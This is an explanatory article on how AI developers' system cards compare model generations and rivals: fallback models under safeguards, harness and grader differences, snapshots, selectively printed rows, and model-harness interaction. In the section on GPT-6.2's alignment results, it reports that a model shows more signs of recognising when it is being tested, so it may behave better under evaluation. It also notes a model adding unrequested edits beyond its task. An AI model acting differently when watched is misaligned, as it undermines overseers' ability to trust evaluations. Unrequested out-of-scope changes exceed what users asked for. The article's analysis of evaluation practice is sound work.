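# Comparing AI model generations in system cards: how developers report baselines and where the comparisons mislead

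## What is compared in a system card, and how is the comparison laid out?

A system card is a document published with a new AI model, in which the developer reports how it tested the model, which risks it found and what protections it put in place. Much of the testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An outsider can learn very little from a single score, such as 29% on a coding test, so developers print the scores of earlier or rival models next to it as baselines. Readers treat the difference as a measure of progress or danger, and developers do much the same when they decide how much protection a new model needs.

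Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, is a fair specimen. On SWE-Bench Pro, where a model has to fix real problems in public software projects, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives 80.3% for Fable 5, 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model on general release. So Fable 5 is eleven points up on the last model and nearly 22 ahead of OpenAI. That is how most people will read the row, and it may even be about right, but four numbers are a thin basis for saying so. A fuller version of the table appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Six of its rows, with the columns rearranged and a dash where Anthropic printed no figure:

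| Benchmark | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (%) | 80 | 80.3 | 69.2 | 77.8 | 54.2 | 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | 84.3 | 88.0 | 82.7 | – | 70.7 (Gemini CLI) | 83.4 (Codex CLI) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (%) | – | 64.5 | 57.9 | 64.7 | 51.4 | 52.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (%) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 85.4 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
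| FrontierCode, Diamond subset (%) | 29.3 | – | 13.4 | – | – | 5.7 |
| GDPval-AA (Elo rating) | 1932 | – | 1890 | – | 1314 | 1769 |

### Columns, rows and small print

Each column generally represents a separate model, but Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. They differ in their safeguards, the classifiers and other controls that block some requests or send them elsewhere. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners with some of these safeguards lifted. On Fable 5, when a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or extracting the model's abilities to train a competitor, Opus 4.8 answers instead.

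The Fable 5 column therefore includes some work done by Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks in a command-line environment, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 finished 20.9% of Fable 5's trials after a safety refusal. Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Because the two models have identical weights, the 3.7-point difference is due to the safeguards, apart from chance variation between runs.

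In the launch table, Anthropic used an asterisk to mark values where Fable 5 scores slightly below Mythos 5 because of the fallback, according to a caption in The Decoder. That probably explains a small mismatch on SWE-bench Pro, where press coverage reports 80.3% for Fable 5, while the system card lists 80.3 for Mythos 5 and 80 for Fable 5. The difference is negligible here, but confusing the two models would be a serious mistake on other tests. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to develop working attacks on software, Mythos 5 scored 78% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. When Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block requests outright instead of rerouting them, Fable 5 made no progress on its offensive cyber tasks.

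How often the fallback happens depends on the work, so an average over ordinary users is a poor guide to how often it happened on a particular benchmark. Anthropic puts it at under 5% of ordinary sessions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured about 8% on its own index. On Terminal-Bench, it happened in one trial in five.

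The rows can also mislead, starting with their units. GDPval-AA, a test of professional knowledge work, uses Elo ratings, as chess does, and only the gap between two ratings is meaningful. Because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary, percentage changes are meaningless, including the 2.2% gain The Decoder reports from Opus 4.8's 1890 to Fable 5's 1932. Under the usual Elo formula, that 42-point lead means Fable 5 would win about 56% of its pairings with Opus 4.8. For FrontierSWE, which is not among the rows above, Anthropic reports average rank, where lower is better, so Fable 5's 2.12 beats GPT-5.5's 3.94.

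The comparison also depends on which rows the summary table includes. For Cognition's FrontierCode, the table includes only the Diamond subset, where Fable 5 scores more than twice as high as Opus 4.8. On the Main subset, reported later in the card, Fable 5 scores 46.3% and Opus 4.8 scores 34.3%, which is still a solid lead but a much smaller ratio. A missing result can also be informative. Anthropic gives no Fable 5 result for ProgramBench, in which a model reconstructs a program from its compiled form, because Fable 5's cyber classifiers block that kind of task.

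Most of the remaining information is in the notes, which rely on three terms, reasoning effort, harness and grader. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 at maximum effort by default and averaged the results over five trials, but it ran Terminal-Bench at "high" and FrontierCode at "xhigh". A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives a model tools, manages its memory and turns its text into actions. The Terminal-Bench row gives harnesses in brackets. GPT-5.5's figure comes from Codex CLI and Gemini's from Gemini CLI, while Anthropic ran the Claude models in mini-SWE-agent. A grader is the program, person or AI model that decides whether an answer counts. FrontierCode combines hidden software tests with a weighted list of criteria, some of which an AI model checks, and the same runs give Fable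 5 a score of 29.3% and a pass rate of 30.2%.

Elicitation covers everything testers do to bring out a model's best performance, from the wording of the prompt to the number of attempts and the amount of computing power allowed. For example, OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can operate a computer through its screen. In a footnote in the card, Anthropic attributes changes in the "Mythos" score on this test to two changes in its testing setup that left the model itself unchanged. It fixed a bug in a zoom tool and raised the limit on what the model may write per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text).

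### Three comparisons in one format

A system card compares the new model with its predecessor, with rival models, and with the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. These comparisons support different conclusions, even though the numbers look similar on the page.

A developer has the best chance of a fair test when it compares a new model with a predecessor, because it owns both and can run them side by side, but it still has to choose which predecessor. Fable 5 beats Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro by 10.8 points. It beats Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class that Anthropic had given only to selected partners, by 2.2. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Mythos 5 with tools scores 0.2 points below Mythos Preview, and Anthropic tells existing users to expect something "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" what they had. Opus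 4.8 is the right baseline for a customer who wants to know what is newly on sale, and Mythos Preview is the right one for someone tracking how fast the technology is advancing. A reader who judges the pace of progress by the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 will badly overestimate it.

The same thing happened in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* compares that score with 62.3% for Opus 5.5, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compares it with 56.3% for Fable 5.1. Both comparisons are correct, but the first shows an improvement of 7.6 points and the second an improvement of 13.6.

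Comparisons with rivals are less reliable, partly because developers often copy a rival's figure instead of measuring it. Even measured scores can be produced under different conditions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, it claimed a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in several steps. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra ran at "xhigh" effort and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model took over. Anthropic's June table includes the fallback answers. Either policy can be defended, but the nine tasks are over 7% of the exam, so the choice could matter for a 5.5-point lead. Some claims about rivals specify the conditions more carefully. In a passage quoted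 in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 beat other frontier models "run on the same harness" on RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot.

A risk threshold usually isn't a number, so a model's score can't be compared with it directly. OpenAI defines its Critical level for cybersecurity in words. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. People have to weigh test scores as evidence of whether a model meets that definition. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but conceded in the card that this was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

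Putting a number on the threshold helps less than one might hope. Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5.2 that internal use did not speed up its overall AI research by a factor of two. The blogger thezvi objects that the available estimate is 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that nobody can rule out two on that basis. (The estimate concerns a later internal model, which thezvi takes to be reasonably close in ability.)

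Poor elicitation also matters more in a threshold test than in a comparison with rivals. It may make a developer's model look slightly worse than its rivals, but in a threshold test it may lead the developer to conclude that a dangerous model is safe. This is a good reason to measure dangerous abilities with the safeguards off, as Anthropic does when it uses Mythos 5 to show what the underlying model can do. The threshold result may then describe a model that ordinary customers can't buy.

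### Where the developers publish all this

OpenAI publishes one card per major release as a web page and later adds to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dates from September 3, and by the end of that month OpenAI had added appendices on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on a line of always-on agents. GPT-6.1 Terra is covered in an addendum to the Astra card, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists that addendum beside the full cards. Sometimes one set of results covers two products. OpenAI generally treats the safety results of GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more parallel computation, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computation could matter. Many of the capability comparisons are in the launch post instead. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 9 points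 over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science at less than a third of the cost.

Anthropic puts nearly everything into a single document, which for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages. The capability table is on page 251, and the explanation of its Terminal-Bench row is three pages later. Google and Meta put results in a model card and use separate documents for safety and for test methods, so a result and the condition that explains it may be in different files.

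Developers may revise these documents after release. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three places and changed the effort level listed for one best result from "max" to "high". OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anyone quoting a card should note the version's date.

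The newest releases follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, and the November card for Fable 5.2 each cover one model in two configurations. thezvi notes that Fable 5.2 still hands requests to Opus 4.8 when its cyber safeguards require it, although Anthropic had much newer Opus models by then. In the table that Journal du Net printed, the cybersecurity figure in the Fable 5.2 column belongs to Mythos 5.2. The same table includes Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as a rival, which beats Fable 5.2 on one test of business workflows (53.9% to 51.4%) but has no figure in four of the ten rows. Journal du Net attributes the 74.6% score on Terminal-Bench-Science to Fable 5.2, while Hindustan Times attributes it to Mythos 5.2.

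The GPT-6.2 system card compares the model with GPT-6 Astra on alignment as well as capability. In the card's overview, which thezvi reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports similar results on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but more signs that the new model recognises when it is being tested. This makes the similar results harder to interpret, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better for that reason.

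### What the developers themselves concede

The companies disclose much of this in their own cards. OpenAI warns that its comparison values for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the values it published at launch. It adds that policies, graders, datasets and other measurement details change over time, so scores from previous cards that the current table omits "should generally not be considered directly comparable". The warning appears in the GPT-6 Astra card's section on safety in difficult conversations, but the reasons for it apply much more widely. OpenAI offers the columns within a single table for judging relative performance, and a reader who charts progress by taking one number from each card since 2024 is doing what it advises against.

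OpenAI cautions that it built the set around cases its existing models were handling badly, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Anthropic calls the science test GPQA Diamond saturated, meaning that the leading models score too high for it to separate them, and plans to drop it.

These admissions are useful, but they don't give the size of the effects. A blog post, *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, treats every score as a function of four inputs: the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring. It also offers a guess that small changes to each would reshuffle the top five on most benchmarks. The Terminal-Bench row makes that guess more plausible. Fable 5 scores 84.3%, and GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's own harness. Anthropic also ran GPT-5.5 in the harness it used for Claude and got 83%, while Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard, got 81% in that same harness. Fable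 5's lead is therefore 0.9, 1.3 or 3.3 points, depending on which GPT-5.5 score is used, and it would be larger with the safeguards off. Opus 4.8, at 82.7%, is behind GPT-5.5 on the first two scores and ahead on the third. Neither company's model changed between these runs, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

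## Which model produced each number, and who measured it?

A developer can get a baseline for a system card in four ways. For its own older model, it can rerun the test or copy the figure it published when that model came out. For a rival's model, it can buy access to the public version and run the test itself, or copy a figure from the rival or a third party, such as a leaderboard. All four look alike in the table. Anthropic says in the introduction to the Fable 5 card that figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies or from public leaderboards, "though in some cases we ran evaluations ourselves". A reader has to check the notes on each test to find out which figures Anthropic measured itself.

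### Baselines from the developer's own models

Running the old model again gives the fairest comparison, because the developer can give both models the same tasks, software and scoring. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic did this on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long tasks in which a model operates a computer. The test's creators had corrected some tasks, and Anthropic had found more faults in the setup and grading scripts, so it ran Opus 5 and Fable 5 again on the repaired files. Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available credit, Opus 5 75.4% and Fable 5 72.9%. Anthropic says these results replace the ones in the Opus 5 card and that readers shouldn't compare the two sets directly. OpenAI also recomputed its earlier models' HealthBench scores when it moved to a new implementation of the test for the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

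The drawback is that the old model's published score changes, sometimes by more than the new model's lead. The trade publication R&D World points out that Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 74.6% to 82.7% when Anthropic switched harnesses. Someone who compared Fable 5's 84.3% with the earlier 74.6% would think the new model was almost ten points better, when the difference on the same harness was 1.6 points.

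Copying an old figure takes less work than rerunning the test, and the comparison is fair as long as nothing else has changed. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores between 84% and 93% on ProgramBench, depending on how many working sessions the model gets, and that Opus 4.8 scores between 79% and 88%. According to a footnote, the Opus figures come from the Opus 4.8 card, and Anthropic measured them on a "near-final" version of that model. So the five-point gap is between a finished model and a nearly finished one. The last stretch of training probably didn't change the Opus scores on this test much, but outsiders can't check.

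Some older models now have two or more official scores on what looks like the same test:

| Older model and test | Earlier figure | Later baseline | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 74.6% | 82.7% | The harness |
| Fable 5, OfficeQA Pro | 57.9% | 67.1% (Mythos 5) | Extracted text instead of page images, and no safeguards |
| Mythos 5, Humanity's Last Exam without tools | 59.0% | 57.8% | The later column covers both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
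| Fable 5.1, Chartography without tools | 42.6% | 44.8% | No reason given beside the table |

The OfficeQA row is the most likely to mislead readers. OfficeQA Pro asks questions about old US Treasury bulletins. In September, Anthropic reported 69.0% for Fable 5.1 and 67.1% for Mythos 5, an improvement of 1.9 points, with the documents supplied as text. Its June table had Fable 5 at 57.9%, which makes the gain look like eleven points. But Anthropic explained in September that the 57.9% came from Databricks, the company behind the test, which had the model read the documents as images.

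The Chartography change makes the newer model's gain smaller. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November, gives Fable 5.2 73.4% on this chart-reading test and Fable 5.1 44.8%, a gain of 28.6 points. Fable 5.1's own card gives it 42.6%, which would have made the gain 30.8 points. The difference doesn't affect anyone's conclusions, but it shows that even the newest baselines don't always match the cards they seem to come from.

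### Baselines from other companies' models

When a developer runs a rival's model itself, it controls the tasks and the scoring, but it usually knows much less about how to get good results from that model. Its test software may also be designed around the way its own model behaves. Anthropic found a case of this in BenchCAD, where a model is given pictures of a machine part and writes code that reproduces the shape. The grading program returned errors for a style of output that models like GPT-5.5 used, even though the geometry was equivalent, and a less careful developer could have missed this and published the low score. Anthropic changed the grader to accept that style, and the benchmark's public code now includes the correction.

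The robotics row in the Fable 5.2 table reports RoboDojo scores of 64.9% for Fable 5.2 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, both from Anthropic's internal tests. A 35-point lead is hard to explain by clumsy prompting alone, but GPT-6 Astra's score still depends heavily on how well Anthropic drew out the model's abilities.

Copying a rival's published figure avoids this problem, since the rival had every reason to do well by its own model, but it introduces differences in test conditions. The BenchCAD chart compares Anthropic's models on 1,000 randomly chosen files with OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.6 Sol on all 17,900. Anthropic discloses this and says its subset has historically come within 0.01 of the full-set score, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ArXivMath, a set of problems taken from recent mathematics papers, Anthropic measured Mythos 5.1 at 91.33% and took GPT-5.6 Sol's 86.73% from the leaderboard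 of MathArena, the group that maintains the test. That comparison is fair if Anthropic followed MathArena's procedure closely, which is plausible, but the reader has to take it on trust.

Copied figures are much safer to compare when one outside party has measured every model in the row. The firm Proximal ran all the models on FrontierSWE v2 in its own harness, at maximum effort and with five trials per task. Cursor, which makes coding software, measured the models on CursorBench. Either firm could still have favoured one model by accident, but the developer promoting a new model didn't run the tests.

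Even when an outside party measures the scores, that party can change between system cards. For the held-out part of the Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of law-firm work, Anthropic used to report scores from Harvey, the company that created the benchmark. In September it switched to scores from Artificial Analysis for both its new and previous models. It warns that these may differ slightly from the scores in earlier cards. Fable 5 scored 13.3% in the June card and Fable 5.1 scored 16.7% in the September card, so the 3.4-point difference includes any difference in how the two testers measured.

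### Snapshots

A model's public name can cover several fixed versions, called snapshots. A developer can replace one snapshot with an updated one while customers keep using the same name. Anthropic also uses "snapshot" for versions it saves during training, which others often call checkpoints.

OpenAI takes its baselines from recent snapshots of earlier models, as it notes in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and in the Astra card. This is sensible for a customer deciding whether to switch today, but worse for measuring progress over a year, because the comparison leaves out any improvement OpenAI made to the old model after launch. Suppose a hypothetical model scored 60% at launch and 64% after updates, and its successor scores 70%. The new card shows a gain of six points, although the developer has gained ten since the first launch. Updates can also make a model worse at a particular test,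 in which case the card overstates progress. OpenAI's notice doesn't date the snapshots, so someone repeating a baseline couldn't be sure of having the same model.

Developers may also test an earlier version of a model than the one they release. OpenAI's card for o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, drew criticism because OpenAI had run many of the tests on earlier checkpoints. The results may well have carried over to the released model, but readers of a safety document want to know about the model they are going to use, and they had to assume that the last part of training had changed nothing important.

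Current cards are more explicit about which snapshot was tested. Anthropic says its evaluations use the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise, and that all those in the capabilities section of the Fable 5.1 card do. Outside testers may still receive other versions, including some without training against harmful requests. Anthropic's statement also applies less consistently to baselines than to the new model. The ProgramBench comparison, for example, used a near-final version of Opus 4.8.

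### What a fallback does to a score

Safeguards add a further difficulty, because they can change which model answers in the middle of a test, as when Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5. The resulting score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − f) × N + f × O

Here f is the share of tasks that go to the older model, O is the older model's score on those tasks, and N is the new model's score on the rest. If the tester counts a blocked task as a failure, O is zero.

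With invented numbers, let the new model score 80% and the older one 60%, and let each do equally well on blocked and unblocked tasks:

| Share of tasks blocked | Score if the older model answers | Score if blocked tasks count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 5% | 79% | 76% |
| 20% | 76% | 64% |
| 35% | 73% | 52% |

When the older model answers blocked tasks, the score drops by the share of tasks blocked multiplied by the gap between the two models on those tasks, which may be quite different from their average gap over the whole test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points, and Opus 4.8 finished 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. If those had been typical trials, the fallback would have lowered Fable 5's score by about 1.1 points. Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5, which implies a gap of nearly 18 points on the trials that Opus 4.8 took over. The new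 model may be unusually strong on the blocked tasks. Opus 4.8 also had to continue work that another model had left half done, and some of the difference may be chance. The published figures don't separate these explanations.

Independent testers each had to decide how to handle Fable 5's blocked tasks, and their choices differed. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically, but the Claude Code harness recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. Through the programming interface, a blocked request produced a refusal, and the tester could then retry the request on Opus 4.8 or mark it as a failure.

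The testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 both with its fallback to Opus 4.8 and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and ranked second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th, so more than 37 points of the higher score came from Opus 4.8's answers. On the firm's overall index, the same change lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The effect of a fallback can be hard to detect from the score on a saturated test like GPQA Diamond. Anthropic measured Mythos 5, with no fallback, at 94.1%, less than a point above Fable 5's score with the fallback, because Opus 4.8 is already so good at these questions that giving it a third of them barely lowers the score.

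*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Its pass rate on the tasks it completed alone was 22.8%, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. The pass rate on the tasks where Opus 4.8 took over was 17.6%. The combined rate was 22.0%, about two points behind GPT-5.5. These numbers don't quite fit together, since a 35% share of fallbacks should give a combined rate of about 21.0%. The testers may have counted refusals and completed fallbacks differently, or weighted the tasks in some other way. The reason for the discrepancy matters to anyone using these figures to estimate how much the safeguards lower Fable 5's score.

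A fallback share can look large or small depending on whether it is measured in episodes or turns, so the unit needs to be stated. In one set of ProgramBench runs for the Fable 5.1 card, the fallback model, Opus 5, answered at least one turn in 72% of episodes but under 1% of all turns. Anthropic recommends using the scores from these runs to compare the harnesses in that experiment, not as absolute measures of performance.

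Developers can also change how they handle blocked tasks from one generation to the next. Anthropic reports 17.1% for Fable 5 and 31.4% for Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. In a caption to a different test, Anthropic mentions that Fable 5 scored zero on AutomationBench tasks where its safeguards intervened, while for Fable 5.1 an Opus model completed such tasks. Some of the 14.3-point gain may therefore come from this change, though probably not most of it, because Opus 5 scored 26.9% on the same test. A reader of the summary table would not know about the change.

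### Safeguards off for one model and on for another

A developer can always test its own model without safeguards, but it usually has access only to the public version of a rival's model. Suppose two companies have equally good models that would each score 70% without safeguards, and each company's safeguards block a tenth of the tasks (again, the numbers are invented). If a block counts as a failure, each public version scores 63%. If each company tests its own model without safeguards against the other's public version, both will honestly report a lead of 70% to 63%, even though the models are equally good.

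Real cards have some of this asymmetry. In many rows of the June table, Anthropic prints a result only for Mythos 5, the version with relevant safeguards lifted, next to rivals' public results. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, Mythos 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 28.6% to 27.1%. Physics should rarely trigger a biology or cybersecurity classifier, so safeguards may have made no difference, but even a small effect could erase a 1.5-point lead. Artificial Analysis ran this test independently, but that doesn't establish which configuration an ordinary customer would get.

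Uneven test conditions sometimes put the new model at a disadvantage. For the OfficeQA comparison in September, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 with their production safeguards and Mythos 5 without them, and explained this in the text. Questions about Treasury bulletins presumably triggered the safeguards rarely, but if anything, Fable 5.1's lead of 1.9 points on the harder subset is understated.

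Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives a better idea of the size of the effect, because Anthropic published scores for both configurations. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic took GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 37.3% from the public leaderboard, and there is no matching score for Sol without safeguards. OpenAI has said that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, so they might have interfered with some tasks. If they lowered Sol's score by the same 5.1 points as Anthropic's safeguards lowered Fable's, Sol without them would still be more than 13 points behind Fable 5.1, and the ranking would not change.

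The Fable 5.2 table partly corrects for safeguards. In the cybersecurity and protein design rows, Anthropic uses Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5.1, labels Opus 5.5's results "without safeguards", and in one row uses GPT-6 Cyber instead of GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, apparently to compare less restricted versions on both sides. But the row with GPT-6 Cyber is CyScenarioBench, where each lab's scores come from different tasks, according to the footnote. Mythos 5.2's 76.3% and GPT-6 Cyber's 61% are therefore a poor basis for comparing the two models. For the remaining rows, Anthropic states that the Claude models had their safeguards on unless noted. It doesn't state whether the rivals' safeguards intervened or how it counted the tasks if they did.

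OpenAI avoids the imbalance in its tests of prohibited content by leaving system-level safeguards off for all its models, so the results describe the models alone and may look worse than the product. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant avoided disallowed sexual content in 80.6% of test cases, down from 85.7% for GPT-5.3 Instant, and adds that a separate system-level control is meant to stop graphic material from reaching users. The comparison between the two models is fair, but a parent can't use it to judge what ChatGPT will show.

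### When two parties measure the same model

Readers can check a developer's figure for a rival's model against a third party's. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, while Artificial Analysis reports about 60%. The test has only 66 tasks, so the two-point gap amounts to between one and two tasks, and Anthropic puts the standard error for its own models at 1.6 to 2 points. The gap is too small to suggest that Anthropic handicapped its rival, but it is big enough to affect the ranking. Mythos 5.1, at 60.9%, is three points ahead of Astra by Anthropic's figure and about level with it by Artificial Analysis's. Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, scores below both figures for Astra.

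Anthropic's results for its own models on this test aren't consistently higher or lower than the public leaderboard's either. Anthropic measured Opus 5 at 52.3%, where the leaderboard has 51.8%, and Fable 5 at 42.0%, where the leaderboard has 44.5%. Using its own lower figure for Fable 5 makes Fable 5.1's improvement look 2.5 points larger. On a companion test, Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 is 24.7% and the leaderboard's is 21.4%, so using its own figure makes the improvement look smaller. Anthropic attributes these differences to noise, and the fact that they go in both directions supports that.

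The disagreement over GPT-5.5 on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1 is larger. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) plots OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 at 88.0%, whereas the three GPT-5.5 results in Anthropic's June card are between 81% and 83.4%. GPT-5.5 ties with Mythos 5 and beats Fable 5 by 3.7 points if it scores 88.0%, but loses to both if it scores 83%. R&D World notes that the lead narrows or reverses when all the models use the same harness, so the two companies' figures could both be correct.

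An independent tester that runs all the tests itself can remove some of the doubt. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists results from a single harness. On October 1, it listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64%, GPT-6 Astra at 87.27% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.77%. The first two are about a third of a task apart on an 89-task test, so it shows no visible difference between them, which is still a valid result. Vals AI has since stopped running this version on new releases.

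Independent testers also have limits that developers don't. They couldn't test Mythos 5 after its release because Anthropic hadn't made it available to the public. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation at first declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to share its private questions. As a result, some of the model's abilities had no outside check for a while.

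### Which rows get printed

A table of accurate figures can still flatter the new model, because the developer chooses the tests. Reassuringly, developers do include results where their model loses. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 table includes AutomationBench, on which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores highest. The September table had more such results. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Fable 5.1 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, by 92.5% to 90.0%. Fable 5.1 also lost to Opus 5 on a version of SWE-bench that includes screenshots (54.7% to 59.4%), and it did slightly worse than its predecessor on HealthBench Professional.

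Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored lower on FrontierCode 1.1 at higher effort. The model sometimes added small changes that nobody had requested, and the grader counts any edit outside the task as a failure. Its best score on the Main subset was 50.9%, compared with 53.5% for Fable 5. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced the problem, but it published the scores from the unmodified test. It deserves some credit for this, since it could easily have defended publishing the more flattering result.

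Reporting a few losses doesn't show that a developer chose its tests neutrally. Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 beats every rival listed on 13 of the 14 tests in the November table. In the September summary table, Fable 5.1 didn't come first in five rows: two versions of SWE-bench, HealthBench Professional and two ARC-AGI tests. The November table omits all five, but it also omits several rows that Fable 5.1 won, including SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 4.0. It is on a product page, where developers show fewer results than in a card, and old tests become saturated, so the omissions can be explained without assuming that the developer hid losses. The changes still make it hard to follow one set of tests from release to release.

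Tests that a developer never mentions are harder to spot. On the day of Fable 5's release, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) also gave results for APEX-Agents, another Mercor test. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6%, Fable 5 45.0% and Opus 4.8 42.5%, each with a margin of about four points either way. Anthropic's card has no section on APEX-Agents. This isn't evidence of concealment, because there are far more benchmarks than any card could cover and Anthropic may not have considered this one.

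Empty cells are easier to check. The November table has scores for Gemini 4 Carbon on seven of the 14 tests, and Carbon comes first on one of them. The newest Claude model comes first on the other seven, where the table has no Google score.

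## What has to be held fixed for a comparison to be fair?

Even when a developer measures every model itself and reports every result, whether the comparison is fair depends on what it is supposed to show. A claim that GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 5 may be about the models, meaning the weights that come out of training, or about the systems, meaning each model together with its harness, which is what most customers use.

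To compare two models, the tester should give both the same harness, tasks, grader and computing budget, and treat their safeguards alike, because a difference in any of these can be mistaken for a difference between the models. If the claim is about systems, each model should keep its own harness. A company choosing between OpenAI's coding product and Anthropic's wants to know how each performs as sold, and would learn little from a test that put both models in a third harness its staff will never use. The tasks and grader still have to match, as do the limits on time and money that the company cares about.

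Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 31,000 runs on 22 benchmarks in which models carry out tasks over many steps, and estimated how reliably such benchmarks rank what they compare, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models themselves, depending on the benchmark. A leaderboard can therefore be excellent for choosing a product but, where model reliability is lowest, nearly useless for judging which company trained the better model.

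### Four scores behind one gain

A small example with invented scores shows how the two claims come apart. A developer has an old and a new model, and an old and a new harness:

| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| New model | 58 | 74 | 16 |
| Gain from the model | 8 | 12 | |

The developer tested the old model in the old harness last year and tests the new model in the new harness today, so its card shows a rise from 50 to 74. A customer who replaces both the model and the harness gains the full 24 points. But a customer who already has the new harness gains only 12 points from the new model, and one who keeps the old harness because they have built a lot of software around it gains 8.

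The model's contribution is 4 points larger in the new harness than in the old one. Statisticians call this an interaction, and here it is 74 − 62 − 58 + 50 = 4. The whole gain is then 8 points from the model, 12 from the harness and 4 that appear only when the two are combined. This could happen if the new harness lets a model write and run its own programs and the new model is better at programming. Splitting the 4 points evenly would credit the model with 10 and the harness with 14, but that is only an accounting convention, since switching models gains 8 points in the old harness and 12 in the new one.

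A reader who has only the 50 and the 74 can't recover any of this. Those two scores fit very different stories (again, the numbers are invented):

| Old model, new harness | New model, old harness | Gain from the model | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 58 | 8 or 12 | 12 or 16 |
| 50 | 74 | 24 | 0 |
| 74 | 50 | 0 | 24 |
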